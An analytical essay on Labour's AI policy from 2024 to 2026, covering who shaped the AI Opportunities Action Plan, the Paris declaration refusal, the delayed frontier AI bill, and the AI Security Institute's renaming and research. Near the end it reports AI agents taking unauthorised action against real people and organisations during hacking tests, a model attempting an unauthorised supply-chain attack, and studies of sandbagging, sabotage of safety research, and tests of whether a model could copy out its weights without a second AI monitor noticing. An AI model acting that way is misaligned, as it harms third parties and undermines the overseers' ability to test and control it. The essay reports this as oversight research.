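Clifford began work on the Action Plan on 22 July 2024, according to DSIT's register, 18 days after the election. Keir Starmer dates the commission to "within days of our election" in his foreword to the UK government's *Government response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Ministers had decided the plan's purpose before Clifford wrote it. UKAuthority reported at the time that Kyle meant to put AI at the centre of his plans for growth and better public services, and that Clifford was to examine how Britain could build an AI industry able to compete abroad and how to increase AI take-up.

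Many observers explain Labour's AI policy without mentioning advisers. *The UK needs better AI governance*, a GlobalCapital comment article from August 2026, is typical. It says that Rishi Sunak's government was near its end when it hosted the summit, and that Labour then came in promising growth and embraced AI for that reason.

If ministers did take outside advice, people from the summit were competing with many others to give it. In *Labour's open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul*, one source calls the Tony Blair Institute's access to Downing Street "phenomenal". The institute, a think tank funded in part by the technology billionaire Larry Ellison, says its policy work is independent. Another source says that large technology companies had built relationships with Labour before the election and were ready when it won.

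The American government was another influence. Assured (2025) noted that the institute's new name came three days after the Paris summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked the EU for regulating too much. Democracy for Sale wrote that Kyle had "reportedly" chosen the name to match the Trump White House's approach, but it identified no source, so the timing is the better evidence. The institute's access to models, which is the best argument for moderation, also depends partly on the American government. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* says that in the autumn of 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, the AI minister spent weeks negotiating to keep that access.

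On this view the continuity is weak evidence of advisers' influence, because ministers choose people who already share their aims. A technology secretary who wants growth will appoint a start-up investor, who will then recommend growth. Henry de Zoete came back to DSIT in 2026 to attract investment, regardless of what he had done at Bletchley. An adviser chosen this way will look influential because the government keeps doing what he recommends, even if it would have done so without him.

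But ministers did not choose Clifford's recommendations just by choosing him as author. The government promised to take all of them forward. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found signs that the government had reservations about only two, one on a set of copyright-cleared British media for training AI and the other on immigration. An unnamed industry source complained to Democracy for Sale that ministers had accepted the whole list on the day it came out. When Clifford left in 2025, the Cambridge researcher Maria Luciana told The Stack that his departure exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is".

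Later events weaken her argument. The spending review set aside £2 billion for the plan a week before Clifford announced his departure. The programme continued without him, and Leung took on some of the work on data centres. Clifford may have had more influence on the details. The plan promised continued funding for the institute, which a writer who had not sat on its advisory board might have left out. The politics account therefore explains the direction of policy well, but the contents of particular documents less well.

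This account's claim about Washington has weakened. In November 2026, Andy Burnham called for international guardrails on AI, and AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted his call with Donald Trump's dismissal of the idea. If American pressure determined British policy in February 2025, it no longer did by November 2026, which leaves only the account's claim about prime ministers and their parties.

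### Did the advisers favour growth all along?

A stronger version of the politics account is that the summit-era people were always enthusiastic about AI and saw safety as a way to get it adopted, so they had little to moderate and nothing to recast. This claim is easier to test than the others because these people spoke in public before Labour took office.

The 2023 taskforce's double purpose, growth and safety, gives this account some support. In the full headline of its April announcement, which the AI Now Institute cites in its notes, the government promised to help Britain "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. In June, when the government named Hogarth as chair, Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, spoke of using the technology "to deliver growth and future-proof our economy". In the same announcement, the government promised work on international guardrails and reported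 that AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth spoke only of safety, which he said had been short of resources while AI grew more powerful.

Clifford is the most important case, and he has left the fullest record. His best-known statement came in a television interview in June 2023. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his warning that AI might within two years be behind advances that could "kill many humans". He also warned that without global regulation of AI producers, people might struggle to control very powerful systems. The National (2023) added a comparison with the early days of Covid-19, when it was easy to dismiss warnings about something unfamiliar. According to the IET, the engineers' professional body, Clifford later objected that the headlines about two years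 did not reflect his views. He did say in the interview that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks.

He sounded calmer at the committee hearing five months later, and more like an investor. He told MPs that the risk from the models then available was relatively low and that AI was not a story of "doom and gloom". People had asked him why an entrepreneur would stress safety rather than innovation, and he answered that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". He wanted the burden of testing to fall on the few companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so that small firms could build on their work without checks they could not afford. He said that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". He approved of the Conservatives' 2023 policy paper because its message to everyone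 else, as he summed it up, was to "go to the races". He thought regulators needed more staff and skill rather than new powers, except over the most general systems.

Much of what critics later disliked in Labour's policy predates the Labour government. Clifford already held in 2023 that safety serves adoption, and Michelle Donelan had used the idea before him, though the recasting account treats it as a product of 2025. Labour's unkept promise to legislate only for the developers of the most powerful models also fits what Clifford told the committee, that no new powers were necessary except for general-purpose AI.

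He now drew a different conclusion from rapid progress. In a talk that probably dates from late 2025, summarised by the Science and Media Museum, he cited measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. AI systems could then complete tasks that take humans about two hours, with a success rate of one in two, and that length was doubling every seven months. On that trend, he said, AI would manage a month's work by the next general election. He compared the curve to Covid, as he had in 2023, but the danger he now had in mind was that Britain would fall behind in using the technology. In his parting statement as adviser, reported in Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months*, he was very optimistic that Britain could become "an AI superpower".

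By 2026 Clifford had taken a job at Anthropic, which he describes on his website as helping governments to manage the transition to powerful AI. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fair transition to AI, thought the move showed how far British technology policy had fallen under American influence. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, he blamed a whole sector that sees Britain as an outpost of the United States. Clifford's description of his work, though, is closer to his language of 2023 than to that of the Action Plan. He seems to have believed throughout that AI would soon become very powerful, and to have stressed whichever consequence his job at the time dealt with.

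The claim that the advisers favoured growth all along is therefore about half right for Clifford, the most visible of them, whose early call for global regulation does not fit it. The claim is weaker for Hogarth, who gave safety as his reason for joining the taskforce, and for Leung, given her earlier career. Ilott cannot be judged either way because he has spoken in public mostly as a civil servant.

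### What would tell the accounts apart

Each account leads one to expect different things of the same events.

| | Moderation | Recasting | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the key decisions? | Ministers chose growth, and summit-era people wrote or defended the parts that protected the institute | Summit-era people wrote the growth programme and helped to justify the narrower remit | Ministers and their political staff set the terms, and another author would have written much the same |
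| What did the institute work on? | Extreme risks, including research with no obvious use to the police or the intelligence agencies | More crime and national security, less bias and unfair treatment | Whatever ministers had most recently announced, within limits set by American companies and officials |
| What happens when the prime minister changes and the staff do not? | Work on frontier risk carries on, and the staff press their case on the newcomer | Growth and security remain the reasons for safety work, and bias stays outside it | Policy changes quickly, although the same people are giving the advice |

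Clifford's authorship of the Action Plan is weak evidence for choosing between the moderation and recasting accounts, because he wrote both the recommendations for growth and the promise to keep funding the institute. The decisions in which he had no formal role are more useful, especially the refusal to sign the Paris declaration and the institute's change of name. The recasting account would be much stronger if someone from the summit era drafted or argued for those decisions, and the politics account would be if they came from ministers' offices.

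Research on biological weapons and cyberattacks is not much of a test either, because all three accounts predict it after February 2025. The institute's less obviously useful projects would be a better test. Studies of whether people could keep control of a highly capable system, for example, do not help the Home Office to fight fraud. If they survived or grew under ministers who talked mainly about crime and growth, somebody inside was probably protecting them. A steep fall in research on how AI treats different groups of people would fit the recasting account if it came after the election.

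There have been two changes of prime minister to compare. After the first, in July 2024, policy moved towards growth and security within seven months, although nearly all the institute's leaders had stayed. This supports the politics account, at least on the direction of policy. Those who think the leaders moderated the change can say only that it would have gone further without them, which nobody can observe.

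The change of July 2026 is harder to interpret. Many of the same people were advising Burnham when he told MPs in November, quoting the institute, that AI might outrun human control. In its letter to him, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". This could show that two years of patience inside government worked, or that policy changes when the prime minister does. The letter alone is not enough to choose between these readings, because nobody outside government knows whether officials had told Starmer the same thing and he had not acted on it.

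Circumstances had also changed. Between Burnham's arrival and his warning, American companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a cyberattack that he said had used AI tools had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Starmer might have given much the same warning after an autumn of such incidents, whether or not anyone from Bletchley worked for him.

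## Who wrote the Action Plan and who took the other decisions

Of the four decisions that mark Labour's shift, only the Action Plan has a known author who worked on the Bletchley summit. Its author, Matt Clifford, worked to a minister's brief with a department's staff, so it is unclear how much of the text was his own. Nobody has identified who advised the government to refuse to sign the Paris declaration or to repeatedly delay a law on frontier AI.

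### The brief of July 2024

Peter Kyle announced the commission on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election. In DSIT's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, Kyle, the chancellor Rachel Reeves and Clifford each gave a statement about growth and better lives, and none mentioned safety. Clifford hoped to help the new government "as it makes important choices about where to focus its efforts". He was to deliver his recommendations in September. The same announcement created an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to carry them out.

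Under the terms of reference, which the UK government published that day, he was to consider four things: how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, how it could adopt AI to raise growth and productivity, how public bodies could use AI, and how to strengthen whatever adoption depends on, including data, infrastructure and "regulatory reforms". The terms do not include the word "safety", but in his written statement to Parliament, Kyle promised that the government would "enable the safe adoption of AI across the economy".

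Clifford reported to Kyle. In January 2025 Kyle told MPs that he had commissioned the plan himself and that the government's wish for growth, jobs and better public services had "fundamentally shaped our approach to AI", according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). This fits the politics account, in which ministers chose the direction and then found someone to write it up. There is a little room for doubt, because DSIT dates Clifford's appointment from 22 July, four days before the terms appeared, so he may have helped write his own brief.

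Clifford's brief did not cover safety or require him to discuss the AI Safety Institute, so anything in the plan about the institute came from his own judgement, the officials helping him, or a later request by ministers.

### Whom he consulted and who helped him

The terms provided for interviews with people from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society. Most of the surviving public evidence of consultation concerns business. Two of the plan's claims about time saved by AI are based on "business leader interviews" from August 2024. On 14 August Kyle held a round table with Google, Amazon Web Services, the Startup Coalition (a lobby group for young technology companies) and others. *Tech Industry meetings* (2025) shows that DSIT later received a request for the briefings and notes from that meeting and several others, and released only part of them. Clifford cites the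 Startup Coalition's 2024 manifesto in the plan when he complains about the cost and complexity of visas.

There was also at least one round table at 10 Downing Street. The venture capital firm Air Street sent someone and was then invited, like other participants, to make a written submission. Air Street Press' *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition* opens by addressing Clifford as "Matt". Richard Potter, a founder of the AI company Peak, told the news site BusinessCloud he was delighted that the round table he attended was "almost predominantly UK AI CEOs or founders". He complained that the 2023 Bletchley summit, which Clifford had helped to organise, had dealt with one part of a bigger topic and invited the big American companies while leaving out the British ones. Potter had just had the ear of Downing Street and was not a neutral judge, but his remark does show that some guests understood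 the exercise as a correction to Bletchley.

Clifford may well have spoken to safety researchers too. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, said he had "engaged widely", including with academics and civil society. But the plan has no list of interviewees, and none of its 19 footnotes cites research on the dangers of AI. The footnotes cite work on skills, procurement and regulatory experiments, as well as a report on Google's impact in Britain, which is the source for the estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

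Clifford's helpers are harder to identify. DSIT officials supported the work. Their contribution shows, for example, in the department's estimate of the skills gap, for which the footnote cites only "internal DSIT estimates". In October 2024 DSIT released Clifford's appointment letter in answer to a request about his conflicts of interest, but it withheld the names of officials below the senior civil service, according to its *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024). No document shows that Sam Cannicott was on the drafting team, though he would be an obvious candidate. He worked on the 2023 taskforce before it had a chair and later became DSIT's interim director for AI opportunities.

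### When the text was finished

Clifford's formal appointment as lead reviewer ended on 3 September 2024, according to DSIT, which fits the original deadline. But the plan's text stayed open for at least three more months, since its footnotes include pages that the drafters consulted on 15 October and 3 December. On 10 December Clark told a House of Lords committee that the work was complete (transcript, Communications and Digital Committee, *Scaling up*, 2024). The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, did not understand why it had not been published. Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, replied that the government wanted its AI announcements to "roll out in a sensible order".

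The government's response to the Action Plan cites a page that officials consulted on 4 December, one day after the last dated footnote in the plan itself. The independent report and the response were therefore being prepared in the same week, probably with some of the same officials working on both. This is common in Whitehall when a government wants to publish a review and its response together, and it means ministers had plenty of opportunity to ask for changes.

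In February 2025 a parliamentarian asked in a written question whether the department had edited the plan before publication. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces Clark's answer that the report was independent and that Clifford "regularly updated ministers on progress" before submitting it. Clark did not say whether anyone had edited it.

Kyle also met the companies with most at stake late in the process. According to DSIT (2025), he discussed the plan's objectives with Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January and with Google the next day. If Clark was right in December, these meetings came too late to change Clifford's text, though they may have influenced what the government announced alongside it.

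Even so, the plan reads like the work of one person. Clifford writes "my judgement is that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue", a sentence that a committee of officials is unlikely to put in a government paper. He admits that building national champions will be difficult but says he is confident. The argument is probably his, though details such as those on procurement and pay could have come from almost anyone in DSIT.

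### What the plan contains on safety

The Action Plan has 50 recommendations in three sections. The first has 30 on the foundations of an AI economy, the second has 19 on adoption, and the third has one.

| Subject | Recommendations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data centres | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Data | 7 to 13 | 7 |
| Skills and talent | 14 to 22 | 9 |
| Regulation, safety and assurance | 23 to 30 | 8 |
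| Adoption in the public and private sectors | 31 to 49 | 19 |
| British companies at the frontier of AI | 50 | 1 |

The figure of eight out of 50 recommendations overstates the Action Plan's attention to safety. Recommendation 24 is about letting AI developers mine copyrighted text and data, 27 and 28 are about getting regulators to do more for innovation, and 30 is about the future of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Recommendation 25, on money for regulators' AI skills, and 26, on "safe AI innovation", could serve either safety or innovation. Only 23 and 29 are specifically about safety work, while nearly ten times as many recommendations are about adoption.

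In recommendation 23 Clifford asked the government to support and grow the AI Safety Institute so that it could "maintain and expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience", the last meaning how well society can withstand the effects of AI. His reasons were that the institute was the first of its kind to test frontier models before release, and that its success was "a significant and growing source of international influence for the UK". He also wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the government would regulate frontier models. He wanted ministers drafting any such rules to put a high priority on protecting the skills, trust and working relationships that the institute had developed.

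Recommendation 29 is about assurance, meaning checks that an AI system works as its makers claim. He wanted significant investment in new assurance tools, including an expansion of the institute's grants for research on systemic safety, with the stated aim of increasing trust and adoption. In recommendation 20, he used the institute's record of attracting researchers as a model for a government headhunting team.

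In his brief general remarks on risk, Clifford called Britain's existing approach to regulation "a source of strength" and warned the government to preserve it. He wrote that the government must "protect UK citizens from the most significant risks presented by AI" without getting in the way of AI's potential, but he did not name those risks. He did not mention biological weapons or people losing control of AI systems, the dangers that brought governments to Bletchley. He also asked ministers to consider the interests of marginalised groups when building public trust. A month later Kyle took bias out of the institute's remit, which is hard to reconcile with that request and suggests that the narrower remit did not come from the plan.

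In recommendation 28, Clifford wrote that if regulators lacked the incentive to promote innovation, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and legal powers to override the rules of individual sectors by issuing trial licences for AI products. The body would take on liability for the risks. He suggested starting with small pilots for specific uses.

The third section shows most clearly how he connected safety with growth. He noted that developers in 2024 were training frontier models with 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2019 and expected similar growth by 2029. He had given MPs the same premise after the summit, and in 2023 had concluded from it that governments needed to test the companies' models. In the plan he used it to support recommendation 50, a unit called UK Sovereign AI that would invest in British frontier companies, partly so that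 Britain would have "influence on future AI's values, safety and governance". An adviser could believe in this approach and still be concerned with safety, but the policy it leads to consists of investment, data centres and help for founders.

Recommendation 23 is modest evidence for the moderation account. The brief did not require it, but Clifford gave the institute no target, sum or date, while he asked for a twentyfold expansion of the state's AI computing power by 2030. He also sat on the institute's advisory board. DSIT considered this when it made him an adviser and did not expect the two roles to conflict, but support from a board member is weaker evidence of a fight for the institute than support from an outsider would be.

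### What the government promised in reply

DSIT replied to the recommendations one by one. It agreed to 47, partly agreed to recommendation 13 on British media data and recommendation 21 on visas for graduates, and on recommendation 24 noted only that it had begun a consultation on copyright. Ministers nevertheless spoke of having accepted all 50, as the UK government did in the House of Lords in June 2025. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) contains these replies on regulation, safety and assurance:

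| Recommendation | What Clifford asked for | DSIT's reply | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Support and grow the institute; act quickly to clarify the rules for frontier models | Agreed. Money to come through Spending Reviews; a consultation on legislation; a legal basis for the institute | Spring 2025 |
| 25 | Commit money for regulators' AI skills | Agreed. Departments to work out needs with their regulators before the Spending Review | Spring 2025 |
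| 26 | Include safe AI innovation in all departments' guidance to regulators | Agreed, where a department sees a problem and the law allows it | From spring 2025 |
| 28 | Require all regulators to report each year on how they have helped AI-driven growth; consider a central body | Agreed, but departments would "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activities. No answer on the central body | From spring 2025 |
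| 29 | Invest significantly in assurance tools and expand the institute's grants | Agreed. DSIT would "seek to prioritise" more money for the grants at Spending Reviews | Spring 2026 |

DSIT made its boldest change to one of the recommendations for growth. Clifford wanted to require all regulators to report, and the department softened this into a request to some of them. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, judged in *The UK's AI moment* that the government had agreed in principle to a body that could override sector rules, without committing itself.

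DSIT went further than Clifford on frontier models. He had asked for speed and clarity, but had not proposed a new law or a legal basis for the institute. The department promised to consult on legislation to protect people from "the critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models", which is blunter about danger than anything in the plan. Its reply also covered the institute's legal basis, which ministers had already planned in November 2024. The firmest promise on safety on 13 January 2025 came from the government, although its priorities had supposedly moved away from safety.

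None of this was funded at first. In the same document the government named Culham in Oxfordshire as the site of the first AI Growth Zone, with a data centre starting at 100 megawatts, and announced a new supercomputer. The institute's funding, like much else, had to wait for the Spending Review. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) gives the law firm's view of the balance in its title.

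### Clifford's six months as adviser

On the day the plan came out, Clifford became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. A minister confirmed to Parliament that the government had "directly appointed" Clifford and was not paying him. DSIT's register lists the post as lasting one year, to 12 January 2026. According to *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*, he was to bring together a team from Number 10 and DSIT and work with the department's AI Opportunities Unit to carry out the plan. He thus had influence over both making the government's AI policy and carrying it out, but others controlled the staff and budgets.

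The official register shows no role for him in the plan between 3 September and 13 January, while the text was still changing. But in his farewell post, quoted by the trade publication Capacity, he described a year-long "tour of duty", "first writing and then delivering" the plan from Number 10. That year ended in July 2025, which doesn't allow for a four-month break, so he was probably still working on the text through the autumn and may have known about changes made after September.

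By June 2025, the government had set up an application process for AI Growth Zones, held the first meeting of an AI Energy Council of energy and technology companies, reached an agreement with Anthropic, and increased public computing power thirtyfold with new machines at Bristol and Cambridge. The June Spending Review provided £2 billion for AI, which The Stack reported covered the expansion of public computing power, the institute and training in technology skills, with up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit. So the government did fund recommendation 23, from the same settlement as the computers. Other parts of the plan lagged. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) doubted whether the National Data Library, a central part of the plan's section on data, would ever be launched.

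It is uncertain how much credit Clifford deserves for this. DSIT ran the application process, the Treasury provided the money, and the Bristol and Cambridge machines were Conservative projects that Labour inherited. Clifford gave much of the credit to the "enormous personal investment" of Starmer and Kyle.

Clifford announced on 20 June that he would leave at the end of July, five months early, to spend more time with a sick relative. Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*, reported that he would remain chair of Entrepreneur First and of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Health Tech World, citing Sky News, reported that his departure had nothing to do with policy disagreements. Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, also reported the "tour of duty" without suggesting a quarrel.

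Ministers refused to sign the Paris declaration, renamed the institute and let the frontier AI bill slip while Clifford was their adviser. He also had a seat on the institute's advisory board, which gave him a second way to advise on its work. He did not publicly object to any of these decisions or resign over them. He may have agreed with them or thought they lay outside a job about growth.

In January 2026 the government published a progress report on the plan. The report keeps Clifford's headings and covers regulation, safety and assurance in about a page.

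### The refusal to sign in Paris

The Paris meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 ended with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries, including China, signed. Starmer stayed at home and sent Kyle. A government spokesperson said Britain would not sign because the text lacked practical clarity on how countries should govern AI together and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

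Few people accepted the explanation, since the United States had refused on the same day. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Starmer's spokesperson said he did not know the American reasons. The Guardian quoted an unnamed Labour backbencher who thought Britain had little choice but to go along with Washington, but no press account has identified an official or adviser who pressed for the refusal.

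Someone who had worked on the Bletchley summit could have sincerely believed the official reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. The Paris meeting covered a much wider range of subjects than Bletchley had, from jobs to energy use, and its critics included people worried about extreme risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the dangers. A British official who thought the declaration too vague about security might have advised against signing because it fell short of the Bletchley text. Vance argued from the opposite direction in his Paris speech, against excessive regulation, but his argument also supported not signing.

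Few summit-era people were in a position to make the first argument. Henry de Zoete was at Oxford, and Clifford's notice gave him no duties at international summits. Ilott and Leung ran the institute, whose staff knew the most about the risks in question, and it would have been odd if nobody had consulted them. If Jonathan Black was already back as deputy national security adviser by February 2025, the declaration's treatment of national security would have been close to his field. But the date of his return is not public, and nothing else connects him to the decision.

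The declaration had no legal force, so signing it would also have had few consequences for Britain. That makes the refusal look more like a signal to Washington than an objection to the wording, and the prime minister's office and the Foreign Office normally decide on such signals. The political explanation seems the most likely, though the evidence for it is mostly timing.

### The bill that kept slipping

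The delay of the frontier AI bill is better documented. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, Labour announced that it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Clark, the minister responsible for the bill, told the Lords committee in December that this meant "new binding requirements on a handful of companies". Asked when the consultation would begin, she said only that she hoped it would be soon. She also said that Britain had spent several years "honing just the safety aspects of AI", and that the attention to opportunities was "the step change with this Government".

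In January 2025 DSIT said its response to recommendation 23, including the consultation, would come in spring, but spring passed without a consultation. In February the Guardian, citing three Labour sources, reported that ministers had planned to publish a short bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now preferred a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, which delayed the bill by at least another year. Kyle lost the job that September, and Starmer left office without introducing the bill.

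Clifford had wanted quick action on both frontier models and copyright. In recommendation 24 he wrote that uncertainty over copyright had "gone on too long" and needed urgent attention. Kyle's change of scope tied the two subjects together, so each delayed the other. A law on frontier models now had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries, who were nowhere near one.

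Summit-era advisers and officials publicly supported acting. Clifford had called for quick clarity on the rules, and Ilott and Leung had welcomed a legal basis for the institute. Their names are on documents that ministers approved, so they could hardly have argued against the government's own bill there, but Clifford, as an independent reviewer, could have left the subject out. The delay therefore counts against the idea that the summit's veterans were steering policy on frontier models, since ministers did not follow their advice, at least in its published form.

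The press accounts attribute the delay to Washington and to copyright, and neither reason depended on the institute. A sceptic could still argue that recommendation 23 also gave ministers an excuse for the delay. Clifford wanted any regulation to protect the trust and collaboration between the institute and the companies, which cooperated voluntarily and might become less generous with early access if they faced new legal duties. If officials at the institute feared this, they may have told ministers privately that a bad law would be worse than none, while publicly welcoming the promise of a good one, but there is no evidence that they did.

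### The papers that would settle authorship

The published record shows who was responsible for the main choices. Kyle set the plan's purpose, he and Starmer accepted the plan, and ministers refused to sign the declaration and held back the bill. The record also gives strong grounds for crediting Clifford with the plan's argument, and so supports the recasting account to the extent that someone from the summit wrote the best-known document of the shift. It does not show whether another author would have written something different, or what anyone at the institute advised.

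Four kinds of document would help:

- The draft that Clifford had ready in September 2024, if there was one, set beside the text of December. If the paragraph on the institute was in the first version, he probably wrote it. If it arrived in the autumn, officials, ministers or the institute may have asked for it.
- The notes of his progress reports to ministers, which would show whether Kyle asked for changes and to which recommendations.
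- The written advice that officials sent to ministers on recommendation 23 and on the bill, especially any contribution from Ilott or Leung. A warning from the institute against delay would be the best evidence yet for the moderation account, and a request for delay would badly damage it.
- The briefing that Kyle took to Paris, with the names of those who approved the decision not to sign.

Outsiders are unlikely to see most of these papers soon. The Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold papers about the making of policy unless the public interest in releasing them is stronger, and government files normally reach the National Archives after 20 years, in this case in 2044 or 2045. A parliamentary committee could ask for them earlier. Clifford could tell it the most, but his terms as adviser included confidentiality clauses, and the civil servants who worked with him would need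 ministers' permission to describe their advice.

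## What the institute did before and after it was renamed

Peter Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. His department, DSIT, called the change a "reset" that would produce a "revitalised" institute, but in the same press release Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change. These statements cannot both be wholly true, and the institute has published enough since early 2024 for outsiders to check them.

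DSIT said the institute would now concentrate on the danger of people using AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Besides the criminal misuse team and the defence partnership, the department promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

Ten days later, on 24 February, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation in a written statement. He said the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on". DSIT would handle bias, now outside the institute's remit, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition and its own work on AI assurance. In both the statement and his letter to Chi Onwurah, which the UK government released, he cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people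 who misused them. The press release had not mentioned risks from the models themselves.

Ian Hogarth vouched for the institute's continuity in the announcement, which does not mention Ollie Ilott or Jade Leung, who ran the institute day to day. Adam Beaumont, Ilott's successor, gave a similar account in *Our 2025 year in review*, writing that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated" during the year (Beaumont, 2025).

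### The mission and the research agenda

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung described the institute's mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". By the summer of 2026 the mission on the AI Security Institute's home page was to equip them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute's job had not changed, and its home page still described the aim as advanced AI that was "safe, secure and beneficial".

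The research programme changed a little more. In its first year the institute built tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, AI agents that act on their own, the safeguards that companies put on their models, and effects on society. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, has six subjects:

- cyber misuse
- "dual-use science", meaning scientific skill that could help to make either medicines or weapons
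- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Work on safeguards moved to a separate group of teams that look for solutions. Two further teams work on testing itself. One checks whether the institute's measurements are sound, and the other tries to get the best possible performance from a model so that testers do not underestimate it.

Of the topics on the institute's research agenda, only criminal misuse came directly from Kyle's announcement. The institute called societal resilience a new activity for 2025, but it had already offered grants for research on the wider social risks of AI in October 2024. Everything it had tested in 2024 was still on the agenda. The agenda opens with a paragraph about economic growth, better public services and safe adoption that was typical of DSIT press releases at the time.

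The new wording supports the politics account, because it came with a ministerial announcement and repeats ministers' phrases. The list of subjects mildly supports the moderation account, because nothing substantial was removed from it.

### A count of published work

The institute's blog is the fullest public list of its output. Between 5 February 2024 and 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed 97 posts there, 25 of them from before the renaming. Sorting the posts by title and summary gives these totals:

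| Main subject of the post | Before the renaming (12 months) | After it (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, alignment and human oversight | 1 | 18 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons, crime and safeguards against misuse | 3 | 20 |
| Persuasion, work and other effects on people | 2 | 8 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and general news | 19 | 26 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

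The count is rough. Some posts fit two rows, such as the reports on models that broke the rules during hacking tests, which are counted here under loss of control. The early figures also understate the range of the work, because the institute then tended to cover several subjects in one general post. In May 2024, for example, it reported its tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities together. The blog also shows only what the institute chose to publish. Even so, sorting alone is unlikely to explain the large difference in the first row.

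### Loss of control and alignment

Loss of control means AI systems act against people's intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Alignment is the work of making a system's aims match those of the people responsible for it. Kyle's press release mentioned neither subject, so they are a useful test of the moderation account.

The institute planned this work before it was renamed. In August 2024 its staff announced a series of projects on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. They intended to focus on loss of control and on models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

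This work continued under the new name. Less than four weeks after Munich, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed the possibility of developers "losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" among the risks its staff were working on. That spring the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. One test measured whether a system could smuggle out the file containing a model while carrying out a legitimate task, without a second AI system noticing.

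In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's alignment team set out its own plans in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, which stated that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI is a common term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The team planned to sketch safety cases, look for gaps in them, and turn those gaps into problems that researchers in established fields could solve, which was recognisably the same method as in August 2024.

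Ministers also funded outside research. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, a press release of March 2025, announced a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000. In the headline, DSIT promised more public trust and adoption, but one of the programme's four subjects was how people could monitor and interrupt AI systems that act independently. A larger fund, the Alignment Project, offered researchers up to £1 million each, and the UK government named Bengio among the fund's expert advisers. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including money from partners, and had chosen 60 projects.

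Later studies examined whether models would sabotage safety research, and whether testers could detect "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly in a test. In 2026, during one of the institute's routine tests of hacking skills, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and changed its security arrangements. In October it published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust.

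Thirteen of the 18 posts on loss of control appeared while Keir Starmer was still prime minister and his ministers talked mainly about growth and crime. This is the best evidence so far for the moderation account. Staff who had planned the work before the renaming continued and expanded it afterwards.

There are two reasons for caution. Kyle endorsed the subject in a letter within ten days of Munich, so the staff may not have had to persuade him. Officials normally draft such letters, and someone at the institute may have suggested the passage, but no published paper shows it. The models also gave researchers more to study. A government with no one left from Bletchley might have paid for some of this work once AI agents began breaking into other people's systems, but that does not explain the projects of spring 2025, which came more than a year earlier.

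### Cyberattacks, weapons and crime

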